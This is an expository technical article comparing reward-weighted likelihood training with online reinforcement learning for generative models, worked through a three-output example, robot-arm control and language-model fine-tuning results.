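# Reward-weighted likelihood training and online reinforcement learning for generative models: what each optimises and where they diverge

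## The two objectives and how the reward enters each

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, robot movements or other data after training on examples. If its outputs can be scored, two families of methods can use the scores to improve it. Reward-weighted likelihood training fits the model to a set of scored outputs, giving more weight to those that scored well. Online reinforcement learning has the model produce outputs, uses their scores to adjust it, and then repeats the process with the adjusted model. The code for the two can differ by only a line or two, but they maximise different quantities. In one problem with three possible outputs, a model fitted by the first method gets two thirds of the attainable reward, while the second method's objective is highest for a model that gets all of it.

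### Likelihood and reward

Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution that gives each possible output x a probability p(x), and generating means drawing from that distribution. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy. Most models have a separate distribution for each prompt, but we can leave the prompt out of the formulas because it doesn't change the algebra.

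A language model builds its output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) explains that the model draws one token, appends it to the text so far, and draws the next one based on all the text before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Training usually maximises the log-likelihood, which is the sum of log p(x) over the training examples, where p(x) is the probability the model gives to example x. The logarithm of a probability is zero at certainty and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so giving even one training example almost no probability greatly lowers the log-likelihood.

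A reward function r(x) assigns a number to each output. Sometimes a short program can compute it, such as one that checks the answer to an arithmetic problem. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) uses the file size of an image after compression as one of its rewards. Human taste is harder to program, so researchers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. People compare pairs of responses, and the network learns scores such that the difference d between two scores, passed through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−d), gives the probability that a person prefers the first. People should prefer a response with score 3 to one with score 1 about 88% of the time. The formula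 uses only differences, so the comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scale. The network can also be wrong, especially about outputs unlike any in its training pairs.

### One small problem, two answers

Suppose a model produces output A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. Its expected reward, the average over many draws, is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. Let q be this starting distribution, from which the training samples are also drawn, and let p be the model's distribution as training changes it.

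Reward-weighted likelihood training maximises

L = Σ w(r(x)) log p(x), summed over the samples x in the dataset.

The function w turns a reward into a weight. The simplest weight is the reward itself. Black and colleagues describe two others. The exponential weight, exp(βr), is positive whatever the sign of the reward. The binary weight is one above a threshold and zero below it, which amounts to discarding the poor samples and training normally on the rest.

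Online reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward under the model's own distribution,

J = Σ p(x) r(x), summed over all possible outputs.

In a large dataset each output turns up in proportion to q(x), so L per sample becomes Σ q(x) w(r(x)) log p(x). Its maximum is easy to find. The probabilities must sum to one, and at the best p no transfer of a sliver of probability from one output to another can bring a gain. The ratio q(x) w(r(x)) / p(x) therefore has to be the same for every output with a positive weight, which gives

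p(x) = q(x) w(r(x)) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. With the reward as the weight, the products q(x) r(x) are 0, 0.3 and 0.3. One fit moves the model to (0, 0.5, 0.5), with an expected reward of 2.0. The maximum of J lies elsewhere. Any probability still on B would earn three times as much on C, so the best policy for J puts everything on C and earns 3.

| Output | Sampling probability | Reward | Probability × reward | After one reward-weighted fit | Maximiser of expected reward |
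|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected reward | 0.6 | | | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The objectives differ because L contains the logarithm of the model's probabilities. B has a positive weight, so L tends to minus infinity as the probability of B goes to zero. J has no such penalty. Maximising L therefore gives a reweighted copy of the data that still includes B, while maximising J puts all the probability on the best output.

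A different choice of w can raise the expected reward above 2.0, though not every choice does. A binary weight that keeps B and C gives (0, 0.75, 0.25) and an expected reward of only 1.5. An exponential weight with β = 1 gives roughly (0.18, 0.24, 0.59), which happens to earn 2.0 again. At β = 3 the model puts 99% on C and earns 2.98, close to the maximum, from a single fit. With weights this steep, however, almost all of the training signal comes from one sample in ten, so the result depends heavily on the reward function being right about those samples. Repeating the fit on fresh samples can also raise the expected reward above 2.0.

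### Two gradients that differ in one letter

No formula gives the best p for a large model, so an optimiser makes small changes to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, in the direction that raises the objective fastest. This direction is the gradient, written ∇.

For J the obvious calculation is hopeless, since nobody can sum over every possible text. A small identity rescues it. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇log p(x) = ∇p(x) / p(x), and so ∇p(x) = p(x) ∇log p(x). Substituting this into the gradient of J gives

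∇J = Σ r(x) ∇p(x) = Σ p(x) r(x) ∇log p(x).

The last sum is an average over draws from p, so we can estimate it from samples. We draw an output from the current model, score it, multiply the gradient of its log-probability by the reward, and average over a batch. This method is called the policy gradient. It doesn't require the derivative of r, so the reward can be a file size or a human verdict. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this kind of update under the name REINFORCE and proved that, with a constant learning rate, its average is proportional to the gradient of expected reward.

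The gradient of the weighted likelihood is

∇L = Σ q(x) w(r(x)) ∇log p(x).

If the weight is the reward, the two expressions differ only in the distribution the samples come from, which is q in one and p in the other. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) makes the same comparison between the policy gradient and the gradient of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates expert answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the samples come from the experts and every weight is one.

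For the three outputs, suppose the model stores one number z(x) per output and makes p(x) proportional to e^z(x), as the last layer of a language model does for its tokens. The gradient of J with respect to z(x) is then p(x)(r(x) − J), and the gradient of L is q(x) r(x) − 0.6 p(x). Before training, p equals q, so both formulas give −0.36 for A, +0.12 for B and +0.24 for C, and the first small step is the same under either method.

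The two methods diverge once the model reaches (0, 0.5, 0.5). The gradient of L is then zero for all three outputs, so training on the fixed samples stops. The gradient of J is −0.5 for B and +0.5 for C, so the policy gradient keeps moving probability to C. The gradient of L is zero because B is three times as common as C in the fixed dataset, which exactly offsets C's threefold reward. The policy gradient uses the model's own samples, in which B and C are now equally common, so C's higher reward is not offset.

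### Baselines

Practical versions of REINFORCE subtract a baseline b from every reward. The difference r(x) − b, called the advantage, is negative for outputs that score below the baseline, so updates on those outputs push their probability down. Without a baseline, and with non-negative rewards, the same updates would push it up weakly or not at all. Subtracting the baseline still leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided b does not depend on x.

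Shifting the rewards by a baseline b does not change the expected update when the samples come from the model's own distribution p. Weaver and Tao (2001) prove this in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The baseline contributes b Σ p(x) ∇log p(x) to the gradient, which equals b Σ ∇p(x) by the identity above. This is b times the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always one. The proof requires that b not depend on the sampled output, a condition Williams also imposes, and that the samples come from p. With samples from another distribution, the terms generally do not cancel, so shifting the rewards changes the expected update.

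The baseline does change how noisy the gradient estimate is. At the start of training, the true gradient for C's number z(C) is +0.24. With no baseline, single-draw estimates of this gradient have a variance of 0.67. A baseline of 0.6, the average reward, lowers the variance to 0.41, while a baseline of 10 raises it to 4.75. Both leave the mean at 0.24, but with a baseline of 10, a training run would need many more samples to estimate the gradient's direction reliably.

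The average reward is the usual baseline. Weaver and Tao prove that for long-running tasks it becomes the best constant baseline as the method gives distant rewards nearly full weight, but it is not necessarily the best for one-shot problems. In this example, a baseline of 2.73 would remove almost all the variance in C's component, though no one could know that number before training.

### Reusing old samples

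Drawing fresh outputs for every update is expensive, so most online methods take several steps on each batch. By the second step the samples come from a slightly older model. The importance ratio, p(x)/q(x), corrects for this: multiplying each sample's contribution by the ratio turns an average over q into an average over p. The policy gradient becomes

∇J = Σ q(x) (p(x)/q(x)) r(x) ∇log p(x).

If the ratio is set to one for every sample, the result is the gradient of the reward-weighted likelihood. A researcher who trains on old samples without the correction is therefore doing reward-weighted likelihood training, whatever the method is called.

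The correction is exact only on average. Suppose we use samples from the starting distribution q to estimate the reward of the ideal policy, which always produces C. The ratio is 0 for A and B and 10 for C. A batch of ten samples contains no C about 35% of the time, and the estimated reward is then 0 when the true value is 3. Black and colleagues note that their ratio-based estimator becomes less accurate as the current model moves away from the one that produced the data. Like most people who use this kind of estimator, they clip the ratio, a technique from PPO (proximal policy optimisation) that removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a narrow band around one.

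### KL divergence and its two directions

Several of these methods also need a measure of how far the model has moved. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. For the fitted model p = (0, 0.5, 0.5) and the starting distribution q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), KL(p ‖ q) is 1.06, but KL(q ‖ p) is infinite because the first outcome, A, has probability 0.6 under q and zero under p.

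Authors disagree about which direction of a divergence is forward and which is reverse. Zeng and colleagues call the divergence from the trained policy to a reference policy forward, while *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) uses "forward" only when the fixed distribution comes first. Writing out the order of the two distributions avoids this ambiguity.

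Ordinary likelihood training of a model p on samples from q minimises KL(q ‖ p), because −Σ q(x) log p(x) is the only part of that divergence that depends on p. Weighting the samples by reward replaces q with the reweighted distribution t(x) = q(x) w(r(x)) / Z, so training minimises KL(t ‖ p) instead.

In online reinforcement learning, practitioners often subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model and maximise J − α KL(p ‖ q), where α sets the strength of the penalty. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the solution p = t, where t(x) is proportional to q(x) exp(r(x)/α). This is the same distribution that exponential weights produce with β = 1/α. The penalised objective equals a constant minus α KL(p ‖ t), so maximising it minimises KL(p ‖ t).

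The two methods can thus share a target t but minimise KL divergences in opposite directions. If the network can represent t exactly, both have the same optimum; if it cannot, the direction matters. For example, suppose the target has two separate peaks and the model can only form a single bell curve. Minimising KL(t ‖ p) gives a broad curve over both peaks and the low-probability region between them, because the divergence would be very large if the model missed either peak. Minimising KL(p ‖ t) tends to give a narrow curve on one peak. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) uses the common names for these tendencies, mode-covering and mode-seeking. Large networks are flexible enough that the two-peak example can overstate the difference, but no finite network can represent every target.

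When α = 0, there is no penalty, so the online objective is J alone and its target is the single best output. Exponential weights approach that target only as β goes to infinity.

### Coverage

Weighting does not help with an output that the dataset lacks. If a batch of ten samples contains some B but no C, the reward-weighted fit of the three-output model is (0, 1, 0), with an expected reward of 1, and further training on that batch will never raise the probability of C above zero. Coverage is how well the training samples represent the outputs that a given policy would produce. Uehara and colleagues stress that a fixed dataset has limited coverage, and that the most desirable outputs often lie in the tail of the data or beyond it. A real network generalises from its samples, so it excludes missing outputs less completely than a model with three separate numbers does.

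*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise version for language models. It divides one by the probability that the policy produces an optimal response, then averages the result over prompts. This average is the expected number of attempts needed for the first success, so smaller is better. In the running example it is 1/0.1 = 10, and 22 draws give a 90% chance of at least one C.

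Huang and colleagues prove that online training does not always escape the problem, even though a model that still gives C some probability can draw it later. They construct a case in which the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to draw the best response, yet REINFORCE drives that response's probability down to an exponentially small value while the expected reward keeps rising. Progress then stalls because the model almost never draws the response it would need to learn from. The result holds with exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause, and a KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent the failure.

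An example with three outputs shows the mechanism. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.69 and 0.01, with the same rewards as before. The expected reward is 0.72, and the policy gradient is −0.216 for A, +0.193 for B and +0.023 for C. C has by far the highest reward, but it is so rare that z(C) barely changes. z(B) rises about eight times as fast, so C's probability falls once the probabilities are normalised to sum to one. In this example, C's probability recovers after A's has become small, but in the construction by Huang and colleagues the recovery takes exponentially long.

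### Diffusion models and the denoising loss

Most of the image results in this field come from diffusion models, for which log p(x) is not available. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps until a clean image remains. During training, a known amount of noise is added to a real image, and the network learns to predict that noise. The denoising loss is the squared difference between the added noise and the prediction, averaged over images and noise levels. Flow models, which are closely related, learn a velocity that carries noise toward data, also with a squared-error loss.

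A diffusion model's probability for a finished image is intractable to compute, because it requires a sum over every path of noisy intermediate images that could have led to that image. The denoising loss is used in place of the log-likelihood because, up to the weighting of its terms, it comes from a lower bound on the log-likelihood. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) summarises the derivation. Reward-weighted training of a diffusion model multiplies each image's denoising loss by its weight w(r(x)) and leaves the rest of the training code unchanged.

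Black and colleagues point out that the bound used in place of the log-likelihood is not exact, so the theory that links exponential weights to a KL-constrained maximum of J no longer strictly applies. They regard the weighted loss as only a very approximate way to raise expected reward. A policy gradient can avoid this approximation. With a standard sampler, each denoising step is a draw from a Gaussian whose density has a simple formula, so one can treat every step as a separate decision and compute the gradient of its log-probability exactly. In comparisons on image models, the two methods may therefore differ both in how they handle the likelihood and in where the samples come from, and an experiment that changes both at once cannot show which change produced the result.

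## Reward-weighted regression for robot control and where it matches policy gradient

Reward-weighted likelihood training and online reinforcement learning are easier to compare in robot control than in image generation. A robot's policy is often a Gaussian distribution over motor commands, so its log-likelihood has an exact formula, and the robot can supply fresh samples after every update. The name reward-weighted regression (RWR) comes from this field and covers methods that fit a policy to reward-weighted samples, either once or in alternating rounds of sampling and fitting. When the weight is the reward itself, RWR starts in the same direction as the policy gradient. If every round uses fresh samples, the two methods also stop changing at the same policies, under conditions given below. They differ in how far they move the policy before drawing new samples.

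### An arm with more joints than it needs

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, wanted a robot arm to learn to move its hand along a prescribed path. An engineer specifies the path in spatial coordinates, but motors at the joints move the arm, so a controller has to convert a desired acceleration of the hand into motor commands. A formula can do this conversion, but it requires the arm's inertia and the forces acting on it, and small errors in these can make the arm unstable. Peters and Schaal therefore tried to learn the controller from data.

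An arm with spare joints can produce the same hand acceleration with infinitely many commands. Each command's reward is the negative squared distance between it and a default command that pulls the arm toward a rest posture, so the best command is the one that produces the desired acceleration with the least extra effort. Because each command is rewarded immediately, the problem has the same form as the three-output example, with the arm's state in place of the prompt.

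The learner also needs examples of commands that achieve a desired acceleration. Peters and Schaal let the arm move, measured the hand's acceleration, and recorded it as the desired acceleration. Every sampled command therefore achieves its desired acceleration, so the weights only have to favour commands that require less effort.

These rewards are all negative and have no lower limit, so adding a constant cannot make them usable as weights. Peters and Schaal instead weighted a command with reward r by τ exp(τr). After each round they reset τ to the reciprocal of the weighted average of −r, so the weight depends more steeply on reward as the commands improve. In a toy problem with a one-dimensional state and action, learning converged four times as fast with the adaptive τ as with a fixed one.

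The policy is a bell curve centred on a linear function of features of the state. Maximising the weighted log-likelihood of such a policy is weighted least squares, which has the solution

θ = (ΦᵀWΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀWY,

where Φ holds the features of the visited states, Y holds the commands, W has the weights on its diagonal, and θ is the new set of policy parameters. The update needs no learning rate. The spread of the commands around the fitted line sets the width of the bell curve, and that width provides the exploration in the next round.

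Least squares averages its data, and averaging two good commands from different arm postures can produce a bad one. To avoid this, Peters and Schaal divided the arm's positions and velocities into small regions and fitted a separate linear controller in each. Within a small enough region, any average of commands that produce the same acceleration also produces that acceleration.

Peters and Schaal tested the method on two simulated arms, starting each with random movements. The three-joint arm learned to trace a figure of eight after about two hours of training, and its commands almost matched the analytical optimum. The seven-joint arm trained for about six hours and tracked nearly as well, though its commands were further from the optimum. Work on the physical robot was still in progress. They chose RWR partly because they considered gradient methods too slow for learning on a running robot,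 but their evaluation on the arms doesn't include a policy-gradient method, so it doesn't test that claim.

### A lower bound on expected reward

The argument that weighted least squares raises expected reward goes back to *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997). The paper studies an update rule, proposed by Hinton in 1989, that can make large changes to a model's parameters in one step instead of relying on small gradient steps. It proves that, under certain conditions, the rule always increases the average reward. The proof maps the rule onto expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between reweighting the data under the current model and refitting the model to the reweighted data. Peters and Schaal generalised this approach.

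The proof is short when there is one prompt and no reward is negative. Let the samples come from q, and let J(q) be their average reward, which must be above zero. The expected reward of a new model p is

J(p) = Σ p(x) r(x) = Σ q(x) r(x) · p(x)/q(x).

If p can produce outputs that q never does, the right-hand side misses their rewards and is too small. That does no harm here, since we are looking for a lower bound. Now let t(x) = q(x) r(x) / J(q), the distribution that a single reward-weighted fit aims for. Substituting it gives

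J(p) = J(q) Σ t(x) · p(x)/q(x).

The sum is an average of the ratio p/q under t. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, because the logarithm's curve bends downward. The average of 1 and 9, for example, is 5, whose logarithm is 1.61, while the logarithms of 1 and 9 average only 1.10. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives

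log J(p) ≥ log J(q) + Σ t(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

Training does not change q, so we can collect every term without p into a constant K:

log J(p) ≥ K + (1/J(q)) Σ q(x) r(x) log p(x).

The last sum is the reward-weighted log-likelihood L, so raising L raises a lower bound on the logarithm of expected reward. The proof requires non-negative rewards, since t would otherwise not be a probability distribution. Diffusion models only approximate log p(x), so the guarantee does not hold exactly for them.

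When p equals the sampling policy q, every ratio is one and its logarithm is zero, so the lower bound equals the true value, log J(q). Any model with a higher L than q therefore also has a higher expected reward, even if the optimiser stops well short of the best fit, so large parameter changes are safe as long as they raise L.

The table below shows the bound for the running example, in which A, B and C have starting probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 3. The last column is the exponential of the bound, so that it is in units of reward.

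| Model's probabilities for A, B, C | Expected reward | Reward guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.73 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.50 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.04 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3.0 | 0 |

Training on the fixed samples maximises the value in the last column, so it stops at the second row, even though expected reward keeps rising in the rows below. On a log scale, the gap between the two columns is exactly KL(t ‖ t′), where t′ is the new model's distribution reweighted by reward. The bound is therefore tight only while the reweighted old samples resemble the new model's samples after the same reweighting.

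The same bound applies to language models. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) give a reward of one to the demonstrated answer and zero to all others. With this reward, ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations raises a lower bound on expected reward. They also examine Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which multiplies each example's weight by the model's current probability of that example. They prove that this tightens the bound, but find that it also concentrates the weight on fewer and fewer examples, which makes the model drift.

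With 10,000 training examples, Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised average accuracy on mathematics from 16.7% under ordinary fine-tuning to 27.8%. On medical questions it lowered accuracy from 33.4% to 29.2%, below the 31.4% of the model before any fine-tuning. Adding a KL penalty toward the starting model raised accuracy to 28.8% on mathematics and 42.0% on medical questions. The drop on medical questions without the penalty shows that a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a better model. The mathematics and medical results come from different base models, so the difference in subject may not explain the contrast.

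### The first step and the later ones

The bound also settles how RWR relates to the policy gradient. Its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

(1/J(q)) Σ q(x) r(x) ∇log p(x).

At p = q, the sum is the policy gradient ∇J, so the whole expression is ∇J/J, the gradient of log J. The two methods therefore start in the same direction, and the factor 1/J(q) changes only the length of the step. In the running example J(q) is 0.6, so the step is about 1.67 times as long. With many prompts, the factor would differ from prompt to prompt, which matters for language models. After the first step p no longer equals q, so further steps on the same samples follow the bound, while a policy gradient needs new samples.

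*An operator view of policy gradient methods* (Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux, 2020) reaches the same result starting from REINFORCE. It shows that, when all returns are positive, a REINFORCE update is a single gradient step that moves p toward t by reducing KL(t ‖ p). REINFORCE then draws new samples, which define a new t. If the optimiser instead moves p as close to t as the model allows before drawing new samples, for example by taking a thousand steps per batch, the algorithm is RWR. With one small step per fresh batch, the two algorithms are the same.

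An output's probability can fall at the start of a weighted fit and still end higher when the fit is complete. In the previous section's example, A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.69 and 0.01, and the first policy-gradient step lowers the probability of C, the best output. The weighted fit starts in the same direction, so it lowers C too. A complete fit, however, gives (0, 0.96, 0.04), which is four times C's original probability. It multiplies each output's probability by r(x)/J(q), and this factor is never below one for the best output. With repeated fits on fresh samples, C passes one half in the fourth round. This requires a model that can fit t exactly and a first batch large enough to contain C, which appears on average once in a hundred draws.

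### Repeated rounds with fresh samples

From the original starting point of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the first fit gives (0, 0.5, 0.5). If each fitted model produces the next batch, the products of probability and reward are then 0.5 for B and 1.5 for C, so the second fit gives (0, 0.25, 0.75). The third gives (0, 0.1, 0.9). Over the three fits, the expected reward rises from 0.6 to 2.0, then 2.5, then 2.8.

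Each round multiplies the current probabilities by the rewards and normalises them, so after k rounds

p(x) ∝ q(x) r(x)^k.

After k rounds, each outcome's probability is proportional to its starting probability times its reward to the power k, so the starting distribution matters less and less. C starts with a third of B's probability, but the ratio of C's probability to B's triples every round.

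By the same formula, a single fit to the original samples with r³ as the weight would also give (0, 0.1, 0.9). The two procedures are equivalent only with unlimited data. When data is limited, resampling gives the later fits far more examples of C, the output with the highest reward, which makes up a tenth of the original samples but three quarters of the batch for the third round. A network that generalises may also begin to produce outputs that the first batch lacked, and their rewards can be measured only by sampling again.

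Ghosh and colleagues give a formula for the gain from one exact round. The new expected reward is the old one multiplied by

1 + (variance of the reward) / (mean reward)².

Initially, the variance is 0.84 and the squared mean is 0.36, so the mean reward rises by a factor of 3.33, from 0.6 to 2.0. In the next round the variance is 1 and the squared mean is 4, so the factor is only 1.25. A policy that produces nearly the same output every time has almost no variance and hardly improves, even if that output is poor. Ghosh and colleagues see this as a reason for the common practice of rewarding a policy for staying varied.

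Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that the process always reaches the best policy if the model is unrestricted. Their setting includes tasks with many steps, where an action's weight is Q(s, a), the expected total of discounted future rewards after taking action a in state s. Each round multiplies the action's probability by Q(s, a)/V(s), where V(s) is the average of Q over the current policy's actions. The value of a state never falls, and it rises wherever the available actions differ in Q.

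The theorem has demanding assumptions. Rewards must be strictly positive and bounded, the starting policy must give every action some probability, the values must be exact, and the model must be able to represent any policy. With finitely many states and actions, the remaining error shrinks by at least a roughly constant factor per round. With continuous actions it can shrink more slowly. In the running example the distance from the maximum reward of 3 goes 1.0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.07, and the factor approaches one third, the ratio of B's reward to C's. (A's reward of zero violates the assumption of strict positivity, but A simply disappears in the first round.)

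Štrupl and colleagues also ran the update on a small grid of four rooms, where an agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one. The update converged smoothly over 100 runs from random starting policies. But they computed reliable values for every state before each update, so the experiment illustrates the theorem and gives little evidence about learning from noisy samples.

Adding a constant can make bounded rewards positive, but it slows learning. If we add 10 to every reward in the running example, the factor by which C gains on B each round falls from 3 to 13/11. C then needs twenty rounds, instead of three, to become nine times as likely as B. Adding a constant doesn't change the expected policy gradient when the samples come from the model itself.

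Real networks can't represent every policy, so the global guarantee does not apply to them. But when repeated RWR reaches a fixed point, the gradient of the weighted likelihood on the model's own samples is zero. That gradient is the policy gradient, so the fixed point is also a stationary point for policy gradient. Conversely, Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy in a restricted class is a fixed point of RWR, provided the optimiser can find the best fit. Neither method is guaranteed to find that policy. Štrupl and colleagues expect RWR with a restricted model to converge to a local optimum at best.

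This agreement depends on using the reward itself as the weight. Ghosh and colleagues tried higher powers of the return in another four-room grid, with a policy whose parameters were shared across all states. The agent learned faster at first but ended with a worse policy. Replacing the KL divergence in the fit with a divergence matched to the power removed the problem, and so did lowering the power to one during training.

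### Exponential weights

Many later methods kept Peters and Schaal's exponential weights. One is *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019), which uses only supervised learning steps and can learn from old data. It fits a value function to predict the average return from each state, then fits the policy to past actions with weights exp(A/β), where the advantage A is the return minus that prediction. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) describes the improved policy in Advantage-Weighted Regression as the current policy multiplied by this exponential, and the one in policy gradient as the current policy multiplied by the action value Q.

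The β here divides the reward, so a smaller β means steeper weights. (In the previous section β multiplied the reward; the new β is the same quantity as α, the strength of the KL penalty.) For a single prompt, subtracting the average return only multiplies all the weights by a common factor, which normalisation removes. The target is then

t(x) = q(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

As the previous section mentioned, this distribution also maximises expected reward with a KL penalty. The proof writes the penalised objective as a single sum:

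J(p) − β KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) [r(x) − β log(p(x)/q(x))]
= −β Σ p(x) log( p(x) / (q(x) exp(r(x)/β)) )
= β log Z − β KL(p ‖ t).

Z doesn't depend on p, so the maximum is at p = t. With β = 1 in the running example, the penalised objective is 1.23 there. A model that always produces C gets a reward of 3, but its penalty is log 10, or 2.30, so its objective is only 0.70.

Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the target as a posterior distribution, meaning prior beliefs updated on evidence. The starting model q is the prior, and exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each output. They argue that choosing a target and choosing a method to approximate it are separate problems. On this view, RWR with exponential weights and KL-penalised reinforcement learning have the same target but use different methods to approximate it.

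Exponential weights, however, are not directly tied to expected reward. Repeating the Jensen argument with exp(r/β) in place of r gives a lower bound on the expected value of exp(r/β). This quantity and expected reward have the same best output if each output has a fixed reward and the model is unrestricted, but they may not if the reward is partly random. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and another gives 1.8 or 0 with equal chance, for an average of 0.9. With β = 1, the safe action has a weight of 2.72 and the risky one has an average weight of 3.52, so repeated fitting moves the policy to the risky action, even though its expected reward is lower. Peters and Schaal required a transformation that leaves the best policy unchanged and assumed that their exponential did so. Štrupl and colleagues prove that such transformations can change the best policy, and therefore restrict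 their own theorem to linear ones.

### One peak fitted to two

When a model p that forms a single bell curve has to fit a target t with two peaks, the weighted fit minimises KL(t ‖ p) and covers both peaks. The penalised objective tends to settle on one. It minimises KL(p ‖ t), as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) also points out for language models.

Suppose outputs are real numbers and the target t is an equal mixture of two bell curves, centred at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The model p can only produce a single bell curve. Minimising KL(t ‖ p) gives exactly the curve with the same mean and variance as the target. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1 + 9 = 10, so the standard deviation is about 3.2. Minimising KL(p ‖ t) gives a curve that nearly matches one of the two peaks.

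| Fitted curve | KL(t ‖ p) | KL(p ‖ t) | Outputs between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 3.2 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 25% |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 | 2% |

The target places about 2% of its outputs between −1 and 1. The broad curve is centred on that region and places a quarter of its outputs there. The narrow curve places almost none there, but it also places almost none near −3, where half of the target's probability lies. The broad curve scores 0.25β worse on the penalised objective. Someone who wanted both kinds of output might still prefer it, or might reject both curves and use a more flexible model.

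If the two peaks are different robot arm commands that produce the same hand acceleration, the most likely command under the broad curve is their average, which may not produce that acceleration. Peters and Schaal prevented this by using regions small enough that a single bell curve was adequate within each one.

Minimising KL(p ‖ t), which gives the narrow curve, can quickly drive the policy toward a single action. Ghosh and colleagues point out that PPO also fits its policy in this direction, and they see this risk as the reason PPO needs to clip importance ratios. The covering direction, KL(t ‖ p), keeps the policy spread out without clipping.

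### What repetition does to β

Exponential weights raise a further problem when the rounds repeat. The first round gives q(x) exp(r(x)/β), up to normalisation. If the fitted model draws the next batch and the weights stay the same, the second round multiplies by exp(r(x)/β) again. After k rounds

p(x) ∝ q(x) exp(k r(x)/β),

which is the target of a single round with β/k in place of β. Three rounds at β = 1 have the same result as one round at β = 1/3.

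In each round, the objective penalises only distance from the latest model, so the model can take a moderate step every time and still end up far from where it started. In the running example, one round at β = 1 gives an expected reward of 2.0 and a KL divergence from the starting model of 0.77. After three rounds, the expected reward is 2.98 and the divergence is 2.24, close to the 2.30 of a model that always produces C. Peters and Schaal's adaptive τ increases this drift, because the exponents add up over the rounds and τ grows as costs fall.

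If the penalty in KL-penalised reinforcement learning always refers to the original model, the optimum remains q(x) exp(r(x)/β) however often the method draws new samples. Comparing it with several rounds of RWR at the same nominal β therefore means comparing methods with different targets.

RWR can keep the original reference too. It can draw every batch from the original model, but this gives up the advantage of fresh data. Alternatively, it can multiply each sample's weight by q(x)/p(x), where q is the original model and p is the model that produced the sample. The product of sampling probability and weight is then q(x) exp(r(x)/β) in every round, and β keeps its meaning. This adds noise, because an output that is common under the original model but rare under the new one gets a very large weight when it does appear.

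## Language models trained only on their correct answers

Some tasks come with a checker, such as a set of tests for a piece of code, that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Reward-weighted likelihood training then reduces to fine-tuning on the correct answers. STaR, ReST and ReST-EM, from 2022 and 2023, repeat this process in a loop. The model samples answers to a set of questions, a filter keeps the good ones, fine-tuning raises their likelihood, and the updated model samples the next batch. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe such methods as maximum-likelihood training on selected responses, which makes them a form of the RWR in the previous section.

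In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues compare one round of filtering with online training. They drew four answers to each of 100,000 mathematics questions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones. Fine-tuning the model on these raised its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 15.9% to 24.0%. Two online methods, PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), reached 28.7% and 32.0%. GRPO compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same question. Online training did better, but the experiment covers one model and one round of filtering, and the fine-tuning used a learning rate fifty times that of the online training.

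Later rounds can improve the model because the first round doesn't reach its target. With rewards of 0 and 1, the target q(x) r(x) / Z is the distribution of the model's own answers given that they are correct. A model that matched this target after one round would answer every training question correctly, and further rounds would change nothing. Real models don't match it because they use the same parameters for every question, and because the first batch may contain no correct answer to a hard question.

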